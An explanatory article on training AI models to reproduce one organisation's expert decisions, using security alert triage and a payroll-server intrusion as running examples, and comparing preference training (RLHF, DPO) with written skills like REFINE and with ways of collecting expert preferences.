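# Training AI models on an organisation's own expert preferences

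## What organisation-specific judgement is, and how a model is trained on preferences

Preference training is a family of methods for adjusting a language model using pairs of answers to the same question, each labelled with the one a person preferred. AI companies use it mostly to make general-purpose assistants helpful and pleasant to read. An organisation can also use it to bring a model closer to the decisions its own experts would make, such as how a security team would respond to an attack or how a risk officer would rate the seriousness of a danger. These decisions depend on local circumstances, so no textbook settles them.

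### A suspicious login on a payroll server

At seven in the evening on the last working day of the month, someone logs in to an organisation's payroll server with an administrator's password, from a device the administrator has never used. They open the file of employees' bank details but so far have changed nothing. Salaries go out at six the next morning. The analyst on duty has two proposed responses. One is to isolate the server now by disconnecting it from the network. The other is to leave it connected, watch the intruder, and copy the logs and memory as evidence.

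The threat is realistic. In the first half of 2025, Microsoft observed a criminal group taking over staff accounts at US organisations, including universities, to divert salaries to its own bank accounts. Microsoft's *Investigating Storm-2755* describes a later campaign against employees in Canada. Those groups targeted employees' accounts and profiles, but the aim was the same.

Official guidance leaves the choice open. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises responders to balance quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker or investigate thoroughly. It warns that deliberate delay can be dangerous, because an intruder may gain further access in the meantime. NIST's previous guide, the 2012 edition of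 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, explains that isolation can also cause damage, because some malicious programs regularly contact another machine and encrypt the disk when the contact fails.

A hospital might reasonably isolate a compromised payroll server if the server shares a login directory with the patient-records system and a single analyst covers the night. An intruder could move quickly from payroll to clinical data, and nobody would be free to watch closely enough to notice. That would do more harm than paying salaries late.

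A bank might reasonably watch the intruder rather than disconnect the server immediately. Suppose a second employee must approve every change of bank details before money leaves, so the intruder cannot steal salaries tonight, and a full team monitors the network around the clock. The bank also suspects that the same intruder is inside other systems. Disconnecting one server would alert the intruder before the bank learns which other systems are affected.

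For a retailer, the answer may depend on pay day. If twenty thousand hourly-paid staff rely on the six o'clock payroll run and there is no manual substitute, it is defensible to keep watching until the payments have gone out. If the retailer has a tested paper procedure, it would lose little by isolating at once.

A real retailer faced a choice of this kind in spring 2025, when attackers impersonated an employee of the Co-op, a British grocery, insurance and funeral group, and got the employee's account reset. The Co-op's chief digital information officer, Rob Elsey, described the response in the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Six days after the first intrusion, his staff saw software in one zone of the network trying to connect to the attackers' website. With some 4,000 web contacts a minute to check, they could not be sure of catching every bad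 address, so they stopped all communication in that zone. They kept the block for about a week and rebuilt roughly 40 key pieces of equipment. Depots went back to manual processes, and the legal services business stopped taking new clients. Payments and online sales continued because they ran on separate segments. The company also had to consider its "lifeline" stores in the Highlands and islands, where customers have no other shop nearby.

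In the BBC's *'They yanked their own plug'*, Jen Ellis of the Ransomware Task Force called this a good decision for the Co-op, which had chosen a short disruption to avoid a longer one. The Co-op told Parliament that it had prevented the deployment of ransomware, which supports her view. That outcome is much weaker evidence for doing the same at a company whose tills are in the affected zone.

### What makes a judgement organisation-specific

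An organisation-specific judgement is a decision whose right answer depends on one organisation's assets, obligations, priorities and tolerance for risk. In the payroll case, these are what the server connects to, what the employer owes its staff and regulators, whether it puts pay or secrecy first, and how much risk it will accept overnight.

Security practitioners already build this idea into their procedures. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, publishes a method for deciding how urgently to repair software flaws. CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* separates global facts, on which nearly everyone should agree, from factors specific to one organisation. In its example, a flaw has little effect on public safety but gives an attacker full technical control. One team might repair it on the normal schedule and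 another ahead of schedule, and both can be right, provided each documents its choice and applies it consistently. CERT/CC's *Risk Tolerance and Response Priority* traces such differences to how an organisation weighs the burden of changing a working system against the risk of leaving it open to attack. An organisation more worried about making changes will put off more repairs. The payroll analyst makes much the same trade-off, but has less time to decide.

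Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, take a similar view of alert triage, the sorting of security alerts into those an analyst can dismiss and those that need attention. They built a triage system for a large company and tested it on its analysts' dispositions, the decisions recorded for each alert, such as dismiss or escalate. They treat these records as a reflection of that company's assets and risk tolerance, not as a universal ground truth. They add that the standards behind the records change over time, so any training set reflects the standards of the period it comes from.

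Organisation-specific judgement is different from factual knowledge, even when the facts are specific to the organisation. Whether the administrator is travelling this week has one answer, and anyone with access to the calendar can find it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a large class of alerts as "benign triggers", in which a detection rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that environment. If the payroll login belongs to an administrator with a new laptop, checking the equipment register resolves the alert. A model with a search tool can do this without training on preferences. Judgement is needed when the facts are known and both responses still look defensible.

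Organisation-specific judgement is also different from personal taste in style. An organisation need not care whether an analyst prefers short bullet points or full paragraphs, but it does care if one analyst isolates payroll servers and another leaves them running. The distinction matters for training because preference methods developed around style. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference fine-tuning as largely about style and subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify. An organisation that wants to teach a decision has to make sure its experts compare the decisions rather than just pick the better-written paragraph.

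Finally, universal rules apply to all three organisations, the hospital, the bank and the retailer. The 2012 NIST guide advised against watching an intruder anywhere except in a sealed-off environment (a sandbox), because an organisation that knowingly lets a compromise continue may be liable if the attacker harms others. The 2025 guide advises response teams to consult their legal department before watching an intruder even in a sandbox. The bank can therefore choose to watch an intruder, but only within limits it did not set. A fixed control should enforce these limits, because training on comparisons can make a model more likely to follow them but can't guarantee that it will.

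The law can also override an organisation's past practice. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, estimated how heavily a set of historical German credit decisions relied on each piece of information about an applicant. Personal status and sex carried about as much weight as property or housing. A model that learned those decisions faithfully would learn the discrimination too. A judgement is therefore right for an organisation only if it meets standards the organisation can defend today.

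The same study gives a reason to doubt that a general-purpose model will have suitable judgement from the start. Weller and Barkett gave five models the same 600 credit cases, half of them good risks according to the historical record. The models applied different tolerances for risk, none of them chosen by a bank. DeepSeek-v3.2 classed 5.5% of the applicants as good risks, and GPT-5.4-mini classed 68%. All five models agreed with the record only about half the time.

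### The model as a probability distribution

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers y for a given case x, written π(y|x). Researchers call the model in this sense a policy, a term from reinforcement learning (training systems by reward) that is unrelated to a company's written policies. Given the payroll alert, a policy might recommend isolation in 60 samples out of 100 and watching in the other 40, and training changes those proportions.

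The simplest training method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which makes a model imitate example answers. Lambert gives the example of a model trained only on web text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, as if writing a list of questions. After SFT, it answers that the capital is Paris. A security team could train a model on its closed tickets, each of which contains a case and the analyst's response. Training would make the model more likely to give that response. But a ticket usually records only what the analyst did, not the alternative they rejected or whether the decision was close.

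### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair supplies the missing contrast. It consists of one case and two candidate answers, and an expert marks the better one. For the payroll server, the case is the alert with its context, and the candidate answers are to isolate the server or to watch it. The hospital's analyst marks isolating it as better, while the bank's analyst marks watching it.

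To learn from many such marks, the standard methods assume that every answer to a case has a hidden numerical score, r, and that experts tend to choose the answer with the higher score without always doing so. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, makes this exact. It is the assumption that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

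P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the chance that the expert prefers A is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, the chance is 73%, and if A scores 2 points higher, it is 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, so scores are only useful for comparing answers to the same case.

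The pairs should come from one organisation, because pooling judgements from organisations that disagree can produce a preference that none of them holds. Suppose isolating scores 2 points higher than watching at the hospital and 1 point lower at the bank. Hospital analysts then choose isolation 88% of the time and bank analysts 27% of the time. In a pool with equal numbers of judgements from each, and nothing in the cases to identify the employer, isolation wins about 58% of the comparisons. The fitted gap is 0.3 points, which is close to indifference.

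A model trained on one organisation's pairs can learn whatever stays constant there, such as a general dislike of downtime. Facts that vary from one alert to the next, such as whether salaries have already gone out, have to be in the case description. Otherwise two sensible decisions will seem to contradict each other.

### The reference model and the penalty for moving away from it

Preference training starts from a model that already writes competent answers, usually after SFT. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of this model, called the reference model, and measures all later change against it, because scores learned from a limited set of comparisons are only a rough guide. A policy optimised for these scores without constraint can produce odd answers that score well but that no expert would accept, or it can lose general abilities.

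The usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In words, it asks how much more probable the new policy makes its answers than the reference model did, on a logarithmic scale, averaged over the answers that the new policy actually gives:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. It grows steeply when the policy favours an answer that the reference model would almost never produce, which is one reason to run SFT first, so that the organisation's normal responses are at least plausible at the start. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, write the goal of preference training as a balance, to be made as large as possible across all cases:

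average score of the policy's answers − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The setting β (beta) controls how closely training keeps the policy to the reference model, and a higher value allows less change. For example, suppose a reference model recommends isolating and watching equally often, and isolating scores 1 while watching scores 0. Moving to 90% isolation raises the average score from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4, and produces a divergence of 0.37. At a beta of 0.1, the penalty is 0.04, much less than the gain. At a beta of 2, the penalty is 0.74, which exceeds the gain, and the best balance is only about 62% isolation.

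### Where the method came from

Lambert traces the modern form of the method to Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2017. People compared short clips of programs learning to play Atari games, a separate model learned to predict which clip people would prefer, and the programs trained on its predictions. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. They started with SFT, then fitted a reward model to human comparisons of answers, then used reinforcement learning against that reward model. OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT in nearly the same way.

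This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some writers also apply the term to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. Shi and colleagues use "RLHF" only for the two-stage method, which avoids confusion when comparing the two. Leading developers now combine preference training with many other stages, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, as it cannot for the bank's decision to keep watching.

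## Whether expert judgement can be written down as rules

An organisation could avoid the work of collecting preference pairs and training on them if its experts simply wrote down how they decide. The argument for learning from their choices instead has four premises:

1. The right decision depends on local context, so a general-purpose model will not already know it.
2. The experts cannot fully state the rule they follow.
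3. They can still choose well between concrete options.
4. What a model learns from those choices carries over to new cases.

Local context alone is no reason to train a model, since an organisation can describe its circumstances in a document. The argument for training holds only if the experts' choices contain something important that the document would leave out. Judging whether experts choose well requires evidence on how the organisation presents the options to them, and judging whether their choices carry over requires evidence on how trained models perform. There is already evidence on the other two premises.

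### How much depends on local context

Two doctoral students worked for fourteen months as analysts in a large university's security operations centre, the team that watches its networks for attacks. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) report in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* that local practice strongly shaped how this team triaged alerts. Analysts followed formal procedures, but they also relied on what they knew about the university's systems, its users and recurring alerts. They spent most of their time collecting evidence from separate systems, and only a small part of it deciding whether the evidence showed a real intrusion.

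One way to measure how much local context matters is to test how often a capable model disagrees with an organisation's analysts when they have given it no instructions. Chen and colleagues ran this test as a baseline for their alert-triage system, REFINE. On 100 alerts about possible theft of Windows password data, the uninstructed model agreed with the company's analysts only 22% of the time. The analysts had dismissed 92 of the alerts, and the model escalated about 85. It could look up assets and threat intelligence, so missing facts probably don't explain the whole gap. On alerts about machines contacting an attacker's server, though, it agreed with the analysts 92% of the time.

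Research on public datasets suggests that such gaps can come from conventions among annotators that a label's name does not reveal. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, gave a commercial decision model the label definitions from 46 published test sets. It did worse than the original papers' methods on 34 of them. Šuppa and Kopčan traced the main cause to such a convention in 18 of those 34. In one dataset of hateful posts, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups. The model applied the label according to its literal meaning and assigned it to 85 posts, while the annotators had assigned it to 150.

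Local context therefore matters a lot for some decisions and little for others. An organisation can find out which by running an uninstructed model on its past cases before collecting any preference pairs.

### What twelve analysts could explain

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested whether analysts can state their reasons. They worked with a security operations centre (SOC) in German-speaking Europe and took six cases from its records. Some were real threats, such as a malicious script that security software had quarantined, and others were harmless, such as a scheduled vulnerability scan. Twelve analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a true or false alarm and to explain why in their own words. They had their usual tools but could not talk to each other. Three reviewers judged the explanations.

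The analysts made 72 decisions and got 60 right, or 83%. For 22 of the 60 they also gave a correct explanation. The paper's headline figure of 39% leaves out three correct decisions that came with no explanation at all; including them brings it down to 37%. (The paper's case-by-case results add up to 23 correct explanations, one more than its total, which makes no real difference.)

The gap was widest for a case in which software developers' ordinary traffic had set off alerts. Eleven analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one of them correctly said why, writing "developer test". Another wrote "download Ubuntu", which described the traffic reasonably well but supported the opposite decision, because a software download is a reason to investigate in this SOC. A reviewer who had only the written case details marked "developer test" as too vague, while a reviewer with information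 from the SOC accepted it. The vulnerability scan was much easier because the asset database identified the machine as a scanner. All twelve analysts classified it correctly, and eight explained it.

Participants who were more confident or had worked longer in IT did not reliably give better explanations. One participant with more than ten years' experience gave some of the weakest reasoning.

These results give only modest support to the premise that experts cannot fully state their rule. Five minutes per case is very little time to write a careful explanation. Four of the analysts had been in the role for less than six months and none for more than three years, so they had little experience for experts. Moosmann and colleagues accept that some analysts may have known the reason and phrased it badly. Every case also had a factual cause to find, so nobody had to weigh a late payroll against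 the chance of catching an intruder. Analysts might explain a trade-off like that better or worse than they explained a firewall log, but the study did not test this.

### Whether a poor explanation rules out a rule

The developer case also shows that experts can explain a judgement poorly even when a rule for it could be written. Ten analysts reached the right answer without citing the firewall's existing written rule, which explicitly allowed the developers' traffic. The alerts came from that rule, so an analyst could have closed the case by pointing to it.

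Justifying training requires the premise that nobody could write instructions that reproduce the experts' decisions, even with the full record of those decisions to work from. This premise is stronger than anything this study tested and much harder to defend.

Security teams write down some of their judgement. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a triage system with fixed criteria for each type of alert. For instance, it flags two logins if they are more than 500 miles apart and nobody could have travelled between them in the time. The system had a false-positive rate of 14.2%, against 24.9% for a single model with the same tools. It also divided the work among several cooperating models, so the written criteria may account for only part of the difference.

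At the university, analysts wrote their own routines into an AI assistant's instructions, including which tools to try first and when to abandon a line of inquiry. Banstola and colleagues noticed that analysts who closed the same type of alert reached the same conclusion by different routes. If this is common, analysts on a team will agree more on their decisions than on their explanations, and asking each of them for the rule they follow will produce several different rules.

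A more promising approach is to infer the rules from experts' decisions. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Policy*, recorded two expert auditors at a large Chinese parcel carrier as they ruled on appeals about liability for damaged goods. A model turned the records into 62 written rules, and the researchers corrected the rules over eight rounds by studying the errors. This uncovered conventions that the auditors followed but no documentation mentioned. For example, a reviewer's comment that began with "C:" meant that the reviewer was reassigning liability and the appeal had succeeded. An outsider with enough examples could still state this convention in a sentence.

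Rules that people write from their own understanding have done less well. When a practitioner at the carrier replaced the 62 rules with a decision tree of four, accuracy fell to about 67%, lower than models achieved with no rules. *SkillOpt* (2026) reports a similar pattern on public benchmarks, where instructions that a model had revised after seeing its own failures beat human-written ones for every model tested in direct chat. Experts' accounts of their own reasoning seem to be a poor source of rules, and records of their decisions a better one. This supports learning from experts' choices, but what is learned could be written in a document instead of trained into a model.

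### How REFINE writes a skill from past decisions

REFINE, developed at Baidu and East China Normal University, is the strongest example of this alternative in security. It uses the analysts' past dispositions to produce a skill, a structured document with instructions on how to judge one type of alert, which evidence to look for and when to use a tool. It does not change the model's weights.

A model first reads 100 past alerts together with the analysts' decisions. It compares the alerts they escalated with those they dismissed and writes a first version of the skill, with sections for core principles, triage strategy, lessons from experience and edge cases.

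REFINE then looks for the skill's failures by picking five alerts at a time, giving priority to threats the skill wrongly dismissed, then to harmless alerts it wrongly escalated, and last to alerts it handled correctly. Dismissed threats come first because they may leave an intruder active, while a harmless alert that stays in the queue wastes an analyst's time.

In the next step, reflection, a model uses the reasoning behind the five decisions, and which of them were wrong, to rewrite the skill. If the analysts treated two similar-looking alerts differently, the model is instructed to find what distinguishes them and make that a condition. REFINE allows up to three rewrites per batch and keeps each one only if recall on the batch does not fall and either recall or accuracy improves. Recall here is the share of alerts escalated by the company's analysts that the model also escalates.

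In the last step, a revised skill must reach a recall of 1.0 on its batch before REFINE tests it on all 100 alerts. At the end of the search, REFINE chooses the most accurate skill that missed none of the threats in the full set. If no skill meets that standard, REFINE deploys nothing and the analysts continue to handle every alert.

In one search on the password-theft alerts, the first skill caught all eight threats but also escalated 44 of the 92 harmless alerts. A revision told the model to dismiss alerts from trusted software, which raised accuracy from 0.56 to 0.86 but missed two threats. Two further revisions got everything right in their own batches of five but scored only 0.22 and 0.21 on the full set. REFINE then went back to the first skill and revised it differently. It eventually found one version with an accuracy of 0.94 that missed one threat and another with an accuracy of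 0.91 that missed none, and the gate selected the second.

Chen and colleagues argue that a simple penalty for missed threats would not have worked, because one edit to a text can lower recall from 1.0 to 0.75. The set had eight threats, so that drop was two missed alerts. Recall jumps this much partly because there were so few threats.

### How well the skills worked on later alerts

The test covered four types of alert. For each, REFINE developed a skill on 100 alerts from an earlier period, and the researchers tested it on 150 from a later one. They gave two other methods the same model and the same budget of 1,000 trial decisions. GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) also rewrites instructions after reading about errors, and keeps any version that does best on at least one example. ACE (agentic context engineering) adds rules to a growing playbook. Neither sets a hard limit on missed threats. GEPA is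 a serious competitor. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) cites gains of up to 20 percentage points over a reinforcement-learning method, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

The table gives accuracy, then recall, averaged over three runs.

| Alert type | Threats: earlier, later | REFINE, earlier | REFINE, later | ACE, later | GEPA, later | No skill, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 50, 66 | 0.780, 1.000 | 0.630, 1.000 | 0.717, 0.843 | 0.727, 0.847 | 0.490, 0.977 |
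| Suspicious programs on a machine (Host-Process) | 40, 60 | 0.763, 1.000 | 0.777, 0.807 | 0.753, 0.580 | 0.730, 0.490 | 0.720, 0.773 |
| Password theft (NTLM-Hash) | 8, 19 | 0.907, 1.000 | 0.537, 1.000 | 0.817, 0.917 | 0.873, 0.490 | 0.547, 0.827 |
| Contact with an attacker's server (PROC2_HEYE) | 9, 5 | 0.990, 1.000 | 0.983, 1.000 | 0.990, 1.000 | 0.987, 0.933 | 0.887, 1.000 |

REFINE caught every threat in all four earlier sets and in three of the four later ones. On the remaining set, suspicious programs, it missed about 12 of 60 threats. That was far better than GEPA or ACE, but the model without a skill missed only about two more than REFINE.

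The perfect scores on the earlier sets are weaker evidence than they seem. At 95% confidence, zero misses in nine threats is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 28%, and zero in eight with up to about 31%. Even these limits are too favourable to REFINE, because the gate picked each skill for having missed none of those same threats. The later sets are a fairer test, and they put the upper limit on the miss rate at about 4% for phishing, 15% for password theft and 45% for contact with an attacker's server, which had only five threats in the later period.

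Because of this caution, REFINE dismissed only about a third of the harmless alerts in the later phishing set. For password theft, accuracy fell from 0.907 on the earlier alerts to 0.537 on the later ones, slightly below the 0.547 that the model achieved with no skill. The skill still had some value, since it caught all 19 threats and the model without it missed about three. But the skill left more than half of the harmless alerts in the queue.

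The right remedy for that fall depends on its cause. About 88% of the harmless alerts in the later period came from software that had not appeared in the earlier one, such as new security tools and newly installed applications. This looks more like a change in the company's software than the drift in its standards that Chen and colleagues describe, and the analysts may have applied the same standards throughout. A model trained on the same 100 alerts would have encountered the same unfamiliar programs.

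The hard limit on missed threats seems to help. When the researchers applied REFINE's final gate to all the playbooks ACE produced, none of the phishing playbooks passed. The suspicious-program playbooks that passed caught only 57.5% of the later threats. The search had to favour caution from the start, because picking a safe-looking playbook at the end was not enough.

In the parcel carrier's tests, written rules made a strong model less accurate at approving or rejecting cases but more accurate at categorising them. Claude Opus 4.6 made the right decision to approve or reject in 82.7% of 139 new cases without rules, and in 77.2% with the 62 corrected rules. Zha and colleagues suggest that strong models follow explicit rules even when their own reasoning is better. Accuracy in choosing the category, a finer distinction, rose from 36.7% to 48.0% with the rules. The categories were the carrier's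 own, so a general-purpose model had less relevant knowledge to draw on. This fits the idea that written rules are most useful where a decision depends on local conventions.

### Written skills compared with trained weights

The clearest advantage of a written skill is that people can read it. REFINE's skills were between about 4,100 and 7,600 tokens long, short enough for a manager to review in one sitting, while ACE's playbooks were between 18,000 and 58,000. *RuleChef* (2026) argues more generally that explicit rules are easy to inspect and version, whereas decision logic in a model's weights is difficult to audit or edit directly.

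However, reading a skill does not tell an auditor exactly how the model will behave, because the model has to interpret the text and may apply a sentence more broadly or narrowly than the reader expects. The carrier avoided this by converting its rules into an ordinary computer program, which gives the same answer every time. On 993 cases the program scored 79.6%, against 69.8% for a model that received the rules as instructions, although the team had also improved the program in other ways. On a further 1,462 cases, the program's consistency brought little extra accuracy. It scored 77.3%, and approving every appeal would have scored 76.6%.

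Updating a skill can be as simple as changing a line. Automated rule correction at the carrier took two to three hours and cost $5 to $10 per cycle, compared with about 70 hours of experts' time when people did it. To change a trained model, an organisation has to assemble new examples, decide how much weight to give the old ones, and train again. Both kinds of change need testing on past cases before going live. The practitioner's four-rule tree made decisions less accurate, and two of REFINE's revisions did well on five alerts but much worse on the full set of 100.

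Experts' corrections can also become lasting rules. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) simulated expert corrections for 299 questions about clinical trials, which the system turned into small programs. On 1,201 other questions, the system's combined score for precision and recall on the values it worked out rose from 77.9% to 84.9%, but its choice of which trials to use did not improve. The rules that carried over were about calculating an answer, which is quite different from exercising judgement.

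A written skill can start from very little data. REFINE used 100 alerts per type, and a team without labelled cases can still write a first draft by hand. Results from Šuppa and Kopčan suggest that a few hundred examples can also be enough to train a model's weights for a narrow classification task. Weight training is often thought to need much more, and *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026) lists it as best suited to large labelled datasets. Šuppa and Kopčan used 500 labelled examples and a separate validation set to fine-tune an open model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. This took about an hour on one high-end graphics processor, while their search for better written questions took 11 minutes and cost $1.66.

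Neither approach is clearly better for confidentiality. An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own machines, as both Baidu and the university did to keep alert data inside. Weight training requires access to the weights or a supplier that offers training as a service, while a skill works with almost any model. But if the model belongs to an outside supplier, the organisation sends the skill to that supplier with every request. A skill also describes in readable form which alerts the organisation ignores, and an attacker who obtained it could try to imitate them. Trained weights would be harder to read, but a model can sometimes reproduce details of its training cases.

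### Which reproduces decisions better

Chen and colleagues did not compare REFINE with DPO or any other method of training a model's weights. No published study seems to have compared this kind of skill with preference training on one organisation's expert decisions, though two studies each cover part of the question.

In *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment*, Ziabari, Chan and colleagues (2026) used data from one company, Netflix, to predict whether a viewer would play something from a row of recommended titles or skip it. They first asked a strong model to argue for both outcomes in the same case. In 77% of 1,246 cases, both arguments passed a check for invented facts. The payroll analyst faces a similar difficulty, because there is a fluent and accurate argument for isolating the server and another for watching it.

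The researchers then tried to make a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, predict what viewers actually did. They measured macro-F1, a score that counts both outcomes equally. The best of nine alternative hand-written prompts improved it by 4.2% over a simple prompt, and several made it much worse. SFT improved it by 12.2%, DPO by 28.4%, and SFT followed by DPO by 32.2%, which matched the company's existing system.

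That is a large advantage for training, and DPO did better than imitation alone. But the labels recorded what viewers did, not expert judgement. The prompts were also written by hand, which is the weaker way to produce instructions. An 8-billion-parameter model may also follow a detailed document less well than the 671-billion-parameter model in REFINE.

Šuppa and Kopčan made a fairer comparison of the methods, though on public datasets and without DPO. They measured how much of the gap between a simple prompt and the original paper's method each approach closed with the same 500 labels. Standard GEPA closed a median of 35% on the eight tasks where they tried it. Their own search, which combined rewritten questions with a small statistical model, closed 72% across 13 tasks, and LoRA fine-tuning closed 97%. Adding the written conventions alone raised scores by 2.5 points, while the full set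 of optimised questions raised them by 14.4. Much of what could be learned from the labels was apparently hard to put into a sentence, which is the best support so far for the stronger version of the premise.

An organisation with about a hundred recorded decisions therefore has good reason to begin with a written skill, which takes little effort and provides a baseline for any trained model to beat. Training becomes more attractive if the organisation has several hundred reliable decisions and the skill keeps failing on cases that the experts get right. Each approach can also help improve the other. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026), researchers trained a model with reinforcement learning and collected the hard cases that it solved but a written procedure did not. They grouped the model's reasoning into strategies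 and used these to write new rules. On all three datasets, a model with the new rules did better than one with no rules.

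## How expert preferences are collected

The quality of experts' choices as training data depends on where they come from and how the organisation presents the options. An organisation can capture choices during ordinary work, ask experts to compare options in dedicated sessions, or convert old decisions into preference pairs. Ordinary work produces many examples of frequent decisions, such as dismissing alerts, but few of rare ones, such as whether to isolate a payroll server, which a team may face only once or twice a year.

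### Choices captured during ordinary work

In *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech (2025) collected preferences from teaching assistants while they graded homework for a probability course at Stanford University. For each student's answer, the assistant saw two suggested comments, one from GPT-4o and one from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that the researchers were training. The assistant could send a suggestion unchanged, edit it, or write a new comment. The system did not influence grades.

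An unchanged suggestion produced one preference pair, in which it was preferred to the other suggestion. An edited or newly written comment produced two pairs, because it was preferred to both suggestions. The researchers had first trained Llama with SFT on comments from past courses. After each assignment they trained it on the new pairs with DPO, and the updated model wrote suggestions for the next assignment. Each round of DPO training used 1,408 examples on average and took about seven hours on three graphics cards. The system ran in two offerings of the course, one with 330 students and 15 assistants and the other with 289 students and 13 assistants.

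Ten current or former members of the course staff then compared comments without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the DPO model's comment 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2%, and in the other 3% they found neither suitable for students. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that is a modest advantage of about 0.35 points. The evaluators also rated the DPO comments as more insightful, at 3.13 out of 5 against 2.79 for GPT-4o and 2.82 for the model with SFT alone. Those who favoured the DPO comments found them more specific to the problem, while those who favoured GPT-4o's found them clearer and more concise.

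The results from live grading are harder to interpret. These figures exclude a fourth round, in which a formatting bug hid students' equations from the models. In the other rounds, assistants wrote their own comments for between 49% and 71% of answers. In the three usable rounds after the first, they chose the DPO model's suggestion more often than GPT-4o's, by 29.7% to 21.1%, 16.3% to 14.8% and 27.5% to 13.8% of all answers. The figures do not rise steadily. Each problem had only one grader and no problem appeared twice, so a change between rounds might reflect a different grader's taste or an easier assignment.

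The DPO model was also weaker than teachers at suggesting improvements. GPT-4o graded comments against a rubric and gave the model 0.16 out of 1 on this criterion, compared with 0.23 for GPT-4o's own comments and 0.32 for the teachers'. Although teachers' comments were the preferred ones in many of the training pairs, the model did not learn everything that set them apart.

One possible reason is that pairs like these can reward style. Suppose assistants edit or write 60% of the comments. Each of those comments yields two pairs and each remaining comment yields one, so a person's text is preferred to a machine's in three-quarters of the pairs. A model can do well on such pairs by learning to write like the staff. In a security team, an analyst's terse note would repeatedly be preferred to the model's tidy paragraphs, whichever action the note recommended.

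Capturing choices this way takes little of the experts' time, because they have to do the work anyway, but it gives the organisation less control over which cases the data covers. At the university security centre where Banstola and colleagues introduced an AI assistant, only experienced analysts used it, and they chose which tickets to use it on. Preferences collected there would over-represent the tickets on which analysts expected a draft to help. Seeing a draft first may also lead an analyst to accept a decision they would not have reached alone.

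### What an edit leaves out

Many workplace tools show one draft instead of two, so the user's edits are the only signal of what they prefer. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same edit can be treated as a preference pair in which the edited version beats the draft, as an example to imitate, or as a penalty based on how much text the user changed. Combining these approaches worked better than using any one alone, although the experiments used simulated users.

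Each way of interpreting a user's edits has a weakness. A busy user may fix only the worst fault in a draft, so the edited version is better than the original but still a poor example to imitate. A draft that the user accepts unchanged produces no preference pair, because there is no second version to compare it with. The amount of changed text is a particularly bad guide to an expert's decision, since replacing "isolate" with "watch" changes only one word but reverses the recommended response.

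A more serious problem is that experts often edit using information the model never had. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 patient encounters for which an AI product had drafted clinical notes. They estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's inputs did not support. For example, a clinician may have seen a new test result or spoken to a colleague.

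Real edits of this kind are not public, so Jeong and colleagues simulated edits to hospital discharge summaries and trained three small models on those edits. Training on all the edits brought the summaries closer to what clinicians write, but the models also made more claims that the patient's notes did not support. An accuracy score for one model fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. When the researchers reversed the unsupported edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement and stayed about as faithful to the notes as they had been.

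The same could easily happen with the payroll server. The analyst might phone the administrator, learn he is on holiday without a laptop, and change the draft's recommendation from watching the server to isolating it. If the case description leaves out the call, a model trained on the edit learns to isolate servers on weaker evidence than the analyst had.

Edits also mix personal habits with shared standards. Jeong and colleagues asked three nurse practitioners whether individual edits reflected one clinician's preference or something more general. All three agreed on only 64% of the edits, and an automatic tagger matched the majority's judgement on 52%. So an organisation can't count on software to remove its experts' personal habits afterwards.

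### Dedicated comparison sessions

In a dedicated session, experts compare options the organisation has prepared, away from any live incident. This lets the organisation cover rare decisions and give several experts the same case, which the Stanford course did not do during grading.

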